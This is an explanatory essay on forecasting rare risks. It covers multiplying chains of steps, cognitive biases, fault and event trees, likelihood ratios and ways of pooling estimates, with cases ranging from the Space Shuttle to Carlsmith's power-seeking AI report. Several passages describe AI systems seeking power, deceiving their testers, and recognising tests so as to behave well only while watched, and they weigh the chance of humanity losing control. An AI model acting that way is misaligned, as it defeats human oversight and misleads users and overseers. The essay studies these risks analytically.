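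The 49% figure assumes that the three routes are independent. If they share a cause, so that either all of them happen or none does, the chance is 20%. If no two of them can happen together, it is 60%. A banking crisis would help an anti-euro party, so the two routes out of the euro are more likely to happen together than if they were independent, and the total chance is a little below 6.9%.

### Six steps to losing control of AI

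The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would gain them. To estimate how likely such systems are to take power from humanity by 2070, he divides the question into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

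| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
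| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the result the most. Carlsmith thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He also thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless the system deceives its testers. For the fifth premise, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the end of human control.

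Carlsmith calls the 5% "highly-unstable", and says that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. When he used low and high estimates for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the steps.

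Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and others to review the report. Some thought its 5% estimate was too low, and others thought it was too high. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that 5% was "much too low". A group of 21 superforecasters gave a median of 1%. They differed most from Carlsmith on whether the damage would grow into a loss of human power, which they thought 5% likely and he thought 40% likely. They also gave a 40% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, compared with his 95%. That last difference is partly about values, so better forecasts of what AI systems will do wouldn't remove it.

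### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls one way of misusing such calculations the multiple stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages that an outcome must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. His example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

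Things with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong. But the later figures look too low. A candidate who had survived five stages would have been winning elections for months, and his chance of surviving the sixth would probably have been well above 50%. If the six figures had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product would have been about 14%.

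People may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will give at most 36% to an outcome with 20 steps, even if every step is practically guaranteed. She could lower the answer further just by dividing the same story into more steps.

Carlsmith acknowledges both dangers. To check for them, he tried a version with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but he admits this is weak confirmation, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this.

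Soares has a more basic objection to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which humanity is safe if any one premise is false. Soares thinks it is more natural to see survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. Researchers must find out how to give AI systems the intended aims, the companies that build them must use those methods, and nobody less careful may build a dangerous system in the meantime. If three things are necessary and each has an 80% chance given the others, the chance of disaster is 49%, the same as for the three independent routes above. Another reviewer objected that Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe happens by a certain date, when we would be safe only after reaching a state in which one is very unlikely.

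A forecaster can validly describe the same future as a chain of steps leading to disaster or a chain leading to safety. If her conditional probabilities were consistent, the probabilities of the two outcomes would add up to 100%. In practice they often don't, because people tend to give every step a moderate probability, which makes the outcome at the end of either chain look improbable. She can check for this by doing the calculation both ways. If she gets 5% for disaster and 30% for safety, she can look for the steps responsible for the gap.

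The opposite worry is that a detailed story makes an outcome seem too likely. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and their geometric mean was 0.47%. The second outcome requires an invasion as well as the suspension, so it can't be more probable than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought the invasion supplied a plausible reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe.

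Maya Bar-Hillel found a similar pattern with bags of marbles, where the right answer is easy to calculate. People could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or seven reds in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven in a row, although that bet had only a 48% chance of winning. They also preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although the seven-draw bet had a 52% chance. So people overestimated the chance of the chain and underestimated the chance of the outcome that could happen in several ways.

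These experiments don't contradict Yudkowsky, because they concern people who judge a whole story at once, while he objects to people who multiply the probabilities of its steps. A reader who finishes a vivid account of an AI takeover and feels that it has a 30% chance may be overestimating it, and a critic who multiplies ten cautious guesses may be underestimating it. Carlsmith also says that refusing to break a claim into steps can hide how many things it requires. That seems a good reason to write the steps down, as long as one doesn't treat the product of their probabilities as final.

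### How a list of causes changes the estimates

Engineers often organise routes to a failure in a fault tree, with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. They showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Some saw six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", while others saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system or vandalism.

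| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Not shown |
| Vandalism | 5.1% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The people with the full tree gave a total of 46.8% to the three missing causes and "all other problems". Those with the pruned tree should have given about that much to "all other problems", but they gave it only 14%. They moved most of the difference to the causes they could see. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. Splitting a cause into two branches increased the total probability that people gave to it.

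Tversky and Derek Koehler later explained such results with what they called support theory. On their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. When someone compares hypothesis A with its alternative B, the judged probability is

s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)).

Describing an outcome in more detail usually brings more evidence for it to mind, which makes it seem more likely. In one study, Stanford students estimated a 58% chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73%.

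A forecaster is therefore likely to give too much probability to the routes she lists and too little to the rest. Someone who lists five ways for AI to cause a disaster and one way for things to go well may give disaster a higher probability than someone who lists five ways for things to go well. The car experiment is also some evidence that including a line for "something else" isn't enough, since people had one and still gave it far too little probability.

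More recent experiments seem to show the reverse. In 2023, Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported 13 experiments on what they called the unlikelihood effect. In one, everyone read that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read that a single kind of flea was responsible for all 58%. Others read a list of seven kinds, each responsible for between 7% and 10%. The second group rated the infection as less likely, on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that a series of small numbers makes people think "unlikely".

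A later team reanalysed the data and found that most people who saw the list still answered near 58%, while a minority gave very low answers. In a new experiment, the team asked 192 people to explain their ratings. Some had averaged the seven figures instead of adding them. Those who mentioned the 58% showed no sign of the effect.

The team then tried to prevent the mistake, in experiments with about 400 people each. Without any help, the list lowered ratings by 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart of the seven risks reduced the difference to 0.23. The difference disappeared when people first solved a similar problem, working out what share of a town's residents owned a car from the share who owned each make. The remedies worked less well in other stories. When 21 small risks added up to a 96% chance of harm from a vitamin deficiency, a pie chart only reduced the difference from 1.39 to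 0.87.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the fault tree and Stanford studies, people had to supply the probabilities, and thinking about each cause brought more reasons to mind. In the flea experiments, people were given the probabilities, and some combined them badly. So a forecaster may overestimate the routes on her list, and readers of her published forecast may underestimate the total. She can help readers by putting the total first and making clear that the parts add up to it.

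### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% shows how much the answer can change when a forecaster is unsure of the figure for each step. To see how such uncertainties combine, suppose an outcome needs two steps, and for each step the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two uncertainties are independent, multiplying the figures can give 1%, 9% or 81%.

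| Figures for the two steps | Chance of this combination | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10% | 25% | 1% |
| One 10%, one 90% | 50% | 9% |
| Both 90% | 25% | 81% |

The median product is 9%, but the rare high value pulls the mean up to 25%. The product is high only if the figures at both steps are high. With more steps, the median usually falls further below the mean.

The mean is the right summary for a forecaster who must state one credence. If we drew one of these combinations at random and then let the event happen with the probability shown, it would happen in 0.25 × 1% + 0.5 × 9% + 0.25 × 81% = 25% of trials. The median is instead the value that the unknown chance is equally likely to be above or below.

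*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist named Bates, applies this kind of analysis to Carlsmith's argument. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. Unlike Carlsmith, he asked them to assume that someone builds AGI, and he set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying their average answers for six steps gives an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe from AI that has escaped human control. When he asked for that probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

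Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The forecasts had a geometric mean of 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and about 5% of them were at 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that people overestimate it because they don't understand how uncertain probabilities multiply.

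Bates took the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if there should be many. He uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander to show that the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any. If God flipped a coin and created either ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would be no surprise.

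But the analogy fails because the Fermi calculation produces a number of civilisations, and two distributions with the same average number can differ greatly in the chance of zero. Bates's calculation already produces a probability of catastrophe, so the overall chance of catastrophe is the average of that probability across the possibilities. If the draws are independent, this average equals the product of the averages, so it stays near 18.7% however widely the answers spread. Bates acknowledges that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and says the distribution matters more to him than the headline figure. The distribution could also matter for policy, since a 50% risk and a 1% risk might call for different plans.

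The distribution shows how much 42 people disagree. It shows how likely we are to live in a safe world only if their answers are a good guide to the evidence. The simulation also mixes answers from different people, so it may pair one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next. Suppose that in the two-step case, half the respondents say 10% for both steps and the other half say 90% for both. Multiplying each person's own two answers gives an average of 41%, but mixing answers across people lowers it to 25%. Bates himself calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. He also notes that he had only one model of how a catastrophe would happen, and that it assumes only one AGI is ever built.

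We also can't work out what a group believes about an outcome by multiplying its published medians for the steps, because the product of a group's medians needn't equal the median of its members' products. When the superforecasters answered Carlsmith's questions, their medians for the last three steps were 25%, 5% and 40%. Those multiply to 0.5% even if the first three steps are certain, yet the superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%.

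### The Space Shuttle

We rarely find out how good such estimates were, but the Space Shuttle flew often enough to test them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger, compared two estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle (Price, 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000 flights, while the engineers he asked put it at about 1 in 100.

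NASA lost two of the Shuttle's 135 flights, Challenger and Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record is overwhelming evidence against the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't show whether 1 in 100 was a better estimate than 1 in 50.

The managers' figure was far below the failure rate of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which Feynman put at about 1 in 25. He thought that great care might reduce this to 1 in 100. He also recalled a NASA paper that gave each engine part its own probability of failure, such as 1 in 10 million for a burst pipe. Nobody had the data to support such a number, and Feynman concluded that someone had chosen the figures so that they would add up to 1 in 100,000. A detailed breakdown can make an answer that people chose in advance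 look well supported.

A machine that fails if any important part fails has many routes to failure. If it has 1,000 such parts, and each fails independently once in 100,000 flights, the machine would fail about once in 100 flights. To avoid this, engineers add backups, so that a failure takes two steps. For example, each joint in the Shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, one behind the other.

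A backup helps much less when one cause can defeat both it and the part it backs up. Suppose each of two seals fails on 1 flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 flight in 10,000. Now suppose the seals fail only in cold weather, which affects 1 flight in 50, and that each then has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the other. Each seal still fails on 1 flight in 100 overall, but both fail on 1 in 200. These figures are invented, but the cold did defeat both seals on Challenger. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued for hours the day before that it was too cold to launch. Thiokol's managers first agreed, then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

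Columbia was lost in 2003 for a different reason. A piece of foam broke off at launch and damaged its wing, and the Shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. A perfect analysis of the seals would not have helped predict this. The engineers' rough overall figure held up better than an analysis of any single cause could have, probably because they based it on how often complicated rockets fail for any reason.

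### Event trees, networks and written scenarios for AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these engineering methods to AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend first writing out how a hazard could lead to harm, then estimating the probability and severity of each path. They say published work on AI often does only one of these. For instance, developers measure what a model can do, but a high score on a hacking test is not an estimate of how likely someone is to attack a power grid.

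One tool they suggest is the event tree, which starts with a single event and branches at each later success or failure. Their example begins when a company releases a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes, which trick people into revealing passwords. In the worst branch, criminals adapt the model for attacks, existing defences miss the new method, and the attackers break into critical infrastructure. With invented probabilities of 60%, 30% and 5% for these steps, each assuming the previous ones have happened, the worst branch has a probability of 0.9%.

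A fault tree works backwards from a harm to its possible causes. Touzet and colleagues start with a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election and ask which combinations of causes would be enough to produce it. An "and" joins causes that must occur together, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An "or" joins alternative causes, whose probabilities she combines as separate routes to the harm. The smallest combinations that would cause the harm show where a safeguard might do the most good.

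A Bayesian network can represent shared causes, which a simple tree handles badly. In this diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and each item has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. For the Shuttle's joint, an arrow would run from "cold weather" to each seal, and the network would give the correct 1 in 200. In a model of AI risk, "the company is in a race with a competitor" might have arrows to both "testers miss the fault" and "managers ignore a warning". Someone who treated the testers and managers as independent safeguards would underestimate the risk.

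The tables are hard to fill in. Touzet and colleagues point out that there is little historical data on harm from advanced AI, and that nobody can test these systems in fully realistic conditions. They therefore suggest training experts to estimate probabilities, then asking for their estimates using procedures that reduce bias. They also recommend Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn from ranges, much as Bates did. Simulation shows how much uncertainty about the inputs affects the result, but it can't make up for missing data, so if the experts' ranges are guesses, the resulting distribution is also a guess.

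Probabilities can also change because people respond to one another. What an attacker learns from 100 failed phishing attempts may make the next one more likely to succeed. An analyst who assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success will underestimate the risk that one eventually succeeds.

These diagrams can include only harms that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the main limitation of current work on AI risk. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance experts estimate how probable and costly each would be. The teams would repeat this regularly, and decision-makers would use the combined results.

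American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A government programme has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the time, the wind and the amount of explosive. That exact scenario has almost no chance of happening, so an insurer that wants to know its total risk has to estimate the probability of any similar attack.

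Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. In the simplest version of their model, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe. Suppose someone imagines a new type of attack that would happen once in 500 years on average and cost $10 billion. Including it raises the estimated loss by $20 million a year.

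Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, since an insurer who examines a frightening story may find that it needs several improbable steps. The experiments give some reason for doubt. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be rich in causal detail, and such detail made a break in diplomatic relations more believable in the Istanbul experiment. Keeping the writers separate from the people who estimate the probabilities may help, but the estimators still have to read the stories. They could first estimate the probability of the broad type of event, and then check that no story within it gets a higher one.

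Even if this works, nobody can tell from the length of the list how much it leaves out. A team that writes 50 new scenarios a year may have nearly covered the important dangers or written 50 versions of the same few ideas. The forecaster still has to judge how much probability to keep for routes nobody has described and for the possibility that the whole breakdown is wrong.

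## Weighing further evidence and combining estimates that disagree

A starting estimate, whether from a reference class, a formula or a chain of steps, leaves out much of what is particular to a case. Suppose about 1 in 20 chemical plants of a certain type has a serious leak each year, so a safety official gives one of them a 5% chance. An inspector then finds corroded valves there. Inspectors find such corrosion at 60% of the plants that leak within the year and at 20% of the others. Corrosion is three times as probable at a plant that will leak, so its likelihood ratio is 3.

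For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the likelihood ratio is P(E given H)/P(E given not H), and the rule for using it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The official starts at odds of 1 to 19. The corrosion raises them to 3 to 19, or 14%. A worker then tells her that managers have cut spending on maintenance. She judges that, among plants with corroded valves, those about to leak are twice as likely as the rest to produce such a complaint, which raises the odds to 6 to 19, or 24%. But if the worker is only repeating what he read in the inspector's report, his complaint has a ratio of 1, and her estimate stays at 14%.

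### Judging a likelihood ratio

The official will rarely have percentages like these, but she can imagine 100 plants that will leak and 100 that won't, and estimate how many in each group would show the evidence. If 90 of the plants that will leak and 85 of those that won't would have a worker who complains, a complaint is weak evidence of a leak, because the ratio is only 1.06. It would seem alarming if she thought only about the plants that will leak, which is an easy mistake to make.

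A rough ratio is often good enough. If the ratio for corrosion could be anything from 2 to 5, the 5% estimate rises to between 10% and 21%. She can also check the ratio by considering the opposite finding. Clean valves would be found at 40% of the plants that leak and 80% of the others, a ratio of 1/2, which lowers the estimate to 2.6%. If she would raise her estimate whatever the inspector reported, she has misjudged one of the ratios.

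The ratio also depends on how the evidence reached her. Suppose a campaigner who wants the plant closed checks 20 parts and reports only the corroded ones. If each part at a safe plant has an independent 20% chance of corrosion, he has a 99% chance of finding at least one corroded part there. His report of a corroded part is therefore almost worthless, but the same report from an inspector who checked only one part would be useful evidence.

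To avoid double counting, a forecaster can ask whether she would have expected each new piece of evidence given what she already knew. Two newspapers that quote the same engineer count as one source. The starting estimate may also already include the evidence. A commuter who bases her estimate only on snowy mornings, and then raises it because of the snow, has counted the snow twice.

### Near misses

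In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. People often cite such events as evidence that nuclear war is likely, but they are also cases in which someone prevented it.

The number of near misses is, by itself, surprisingly weak evidence about the chance of war. Suppose there have been 10 serious false alarms in 40 years, none of which led to war. By Laplace's rule, the next alarm has a 1 in 12 chance of causing one. With an alarm every four years, that makes about 2.1% a year. If there had been 40 alarms, they would come four times as often, but each would have only a 1 in 42 chance of causing a war, so the risk would be 2.4% a year. Ignoring the alarms and applying the rule to 40 peaceful years also gives 2.4%.

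Why each alarm ended well matters much more. Petrov's is fairly reassuring if several independent checks would have caught the error without him, but not if another officer would probably have passed the warning on and his superiors would have believed it. There is a limit to how worrying the whole set can be, though, because anyone who says that each of the 10 alarms had an even chance of causing a war must accept that we had a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding one.

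The Space Shuttle's managers made the opposite mistake. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on several flights before Challenger, but the managers were reassured because the seals had held. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so the erosion showed that something was wrong with the joint. Erosion would be rare in a sound design and common in a bad one, which gives it a high likelihood ratio in favor of a bad design.

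Reports of near misses are weaker evidence when their number depends on how readily people report them. A hospital that starts rewarding nurses for reporting mistakes will record more of them, even though it may be getting safer.

### Tests on present systems

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system it will build in five years will tend to deceive users, so it tests its current system for that tendency. The test gives a positive result for 80% of systems that have the tendency and 10% of those that don't. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it is strong evidence that the current system has the tendency.

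The evidence about the future system is much weaker. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the current system is deceptive if the future one will be, and a 40% chance if the future one won't be. The probability of a positive result is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52% in the first case and 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% in the second. The ratio is only 1.4, and even a perfect test would raise it only to 60/40, or 1.5. The company would learn more by finding out how well such tendencies carry over from one system to the next.

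Drug companies have some idea of how well results in mice carry over to people, because they have tested thousands of drugs on both. An AI company can check, on a smaller scale, whether tests on its older systems predicted how their successors behaved. A tendency that has survived several changes of training method is better evidence than one seen in a single system, especially if researchers know what causes it and expect the cause to persist.

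A clean result is even weaker evidence than a bad one, because a more capable successor may recognise the test and behave well for that reason. A bad result at least refutes the claim that ordinary training could never produce the tendency.

### Theoretical arguments and the chance that they are wrong

A theoretical argument is evidence too. Its strength depends on how much more likely we would be to find such a convincing argument if its conclusion were true than if it were false. Clever people can argue for almost anything, so if all we know is that an argument sounds plausible, we may have been almost as likely to find it if its conclusion were false. The evidence is stronger if predictions based on the argument came true, if able opponents have tried to refute it and failed, and if the same reasoning doesn't lead to false conclusions elsewhere. The argument from counting an AI system's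 possible goals is weak in this last respect, since similar reasoning implied that neural networks could not learn to add.

Even a very good argument can reach a wrong conclusion. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

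Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to show why one should not take a calculated risk at face value. If scientists calculate that the chance of a catastrophe X is one in a billion, they have really estimated its chance given that their argument is sound. Writing A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

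Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of a catastrophe that the flawed argument failed to rule out is then one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, it would almost certainly be because the scientists had made a mistake.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They distinguish errors of theory, such as Kelvin's, from errors in the model or the calculation. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers' model left out a reaction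 involving one form of lithium. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's used metric.

Doubts about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower but could be far higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument should lower an estimate of 99.9999%. They matter less in the middle of the scale, unless they are serious. For example, if a chain of steps gives a risk of 5%, but there is a 30% chance that the chain is badly wrong and the risk is 15%, the overall estimate is 8%.

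### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was preparing to switch on. Some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would allow a probability of disaster of at most about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming this without a further argument was too bold, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

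They also describe an error in an earlier safety argument, for the American collider RHIC. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument treated our survival as straightforward evidence of safety. One analysis behind the argument had about 30 steps. Even with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, far greater than the calculated risk of less than 2 in a billion a year.

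The result depends heavily on P(X given not A), which is the hardest part to estimate. It isn't 50%, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument for RHIC, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the original figure.

To estimate P(X given not A), one can imagine learning that the argument is flawed, but not how, and ask what the remaining evidence supports. Separating kinds of flaw helps. If 9 flaws in 10 are slips that leave the risk at one in a million, and the tenth is a failure of the basic theory that leaves it at 1 in 1,000, then P(X given not A) is about 1 in 10,000. The overall risk in the one-in-a-billion example then falls from one in a million to about one in 10 million. The figures for each kind of flaw are still guesses, but people can argue about them more usefully than about a single number.

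A separate argument for the same conclusion also strengthens the case for it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the new collider. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case we would already have seen the danger from those that cosmic rays create. And if stable, uncharged black holes could quickly destroy the Earth, they would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

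As with the Shuttle's paired seals, a second argument helps much less if one fault, such as an error in a theory both arguments rely on, can defeat both.

The collider has now run for years without harm, but this does little to settle the dispute. A safe run was almost certain whether the risk was 1 in a billion or 1 in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1.

### Three ways to combine estimates

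Estimates often differ between methods and between people. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an outcome at 1%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 17% and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the cube root of 1/99 × 1/9 × 2/3, gives 8%. The table shows how each result changes when one forecaster revises her estimate.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
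| 1%, 10%, 40% | 17.0% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 1 in a million, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

The mean is right when each estimate assumes a different state of affairs, exactly one of which holds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could be the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the answer has a 30% chance of being yes for one city and 80% for the other, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the overall chance is 55%. Likewise, someone who thinks that one of three models is right, but has no idea which, should take the mean of the three results.

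The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which three experts judge three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The mean gives every outcome one third, but the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, and these add up to only 97.5%.

But a single estimate that is far too high can distort the mean. A commenter on the essay imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth who says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

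The median avoids this. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that a few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have mattered to the median in Francis Galton's study of guesses at an ox's weight. The median also works for verbal estimates, as long as one can rank them. A forecaster who suspects that some people misread the question has a good reason to use it, but using it also means ignoring the one person who knows something the others don't. In reply to the lottery example, another commenter said that the tenth person may have looked up the answer.

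The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who all weigh evidence sensibly and give extreme answers only when they have strong evidence. If they all learn something with a likelihood ratio of 2, each forecaster's odds double and so do the pooled odds, which is generally not true when averaging probabilities with the arithmetic mean. But the geometric mean gives a careless "one in a million" enormous influence, and a single 0% makes the pooled probability zero (unless someone else says 100%).

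### When the answer should lie outside the estimates

All three rules give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range if people hold different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two experts have each seen one toss land heads, so by Laplace's rule each gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. If they saw the same toss, 2/3 is the right combined answer. If they saw different tosses, their combined evidence is two heads in two tosses, and the rule gives 3/4.

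Forecasters therefore sometimes "extremize" a pooled estimate by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that random errors pull an average towards 50%, because someone whose true estimate is 98% has much more room to err downwards than upwards.

For rare outcomes, extremizing can push the estimate the wrong way. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, each finds separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and each arrives at 25%. Extremizing would move the combined estimate further from 50%, to below 25%. But the combined odds are 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, so the right answer is 50%. One must know where the experts started to combine their independent evidence. If they started from the same estimate, one multiplies their final odds and divides once by the starting odds, which would otherwise count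 twice.

### What tests on resolved forecasts found

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared several rules for combining forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical questions. The extremized geometric mean of odds did best, and the ordinary geometric mean beat both the mean and the median.

The advantage was small in a later comparison on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The score was the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. With more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122. With equal weights, they scored 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138, so giving recent forecasts more weight made a bigger difference than the choice of rule. Extremizing made little difference to this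 score.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found something similar with AI forecasters. They tested 1,121 pairs, each of which excluded the best single forecaster in its group, to see whether the pair's combined forecasts did at least as well as that forecaster's. Averaging the two forecasts achieved this for 6% of pairs, and taking the geometric mean of their odds did so for 5%. With weights learned from other resolved questions, 28% of pairs did at least as well. Adding a fourth or fifth forecaster brought no consistent gain.

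All these questions resolved within a few years, so they are little help in deciding how to combine estimates of one in a million, or estimates of what will happen by 2070. For an unprecedented event, there are also no resolved cases from which to learn the weights. It is probably better to ask why the three forecasters at 1%, 10% and 40% disagree before choosing a rule. The mean is appropriate if they have different models in mind, but no rule will help if one of them has a different deadline in mind.

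Agreement can mislead as well. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, averaging n of them reduces random error as much as averaging

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously, but where ten of them agree after reading the same report, they may add little to what the report already showed. Extremizing their average would make matters worse, because it treats shared evidence as if it were separate. This may also be why, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. They know a great deal individually and have already shared it.

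### One chain of reasoning or many considerations

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes two ways of using a mixture of arguments. In sequence thinking, one puts everything into a single model, makes a best guess at each part and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, one looks at the question from several perspectives, sees what each implies and limits the influence of the less reliable ones.

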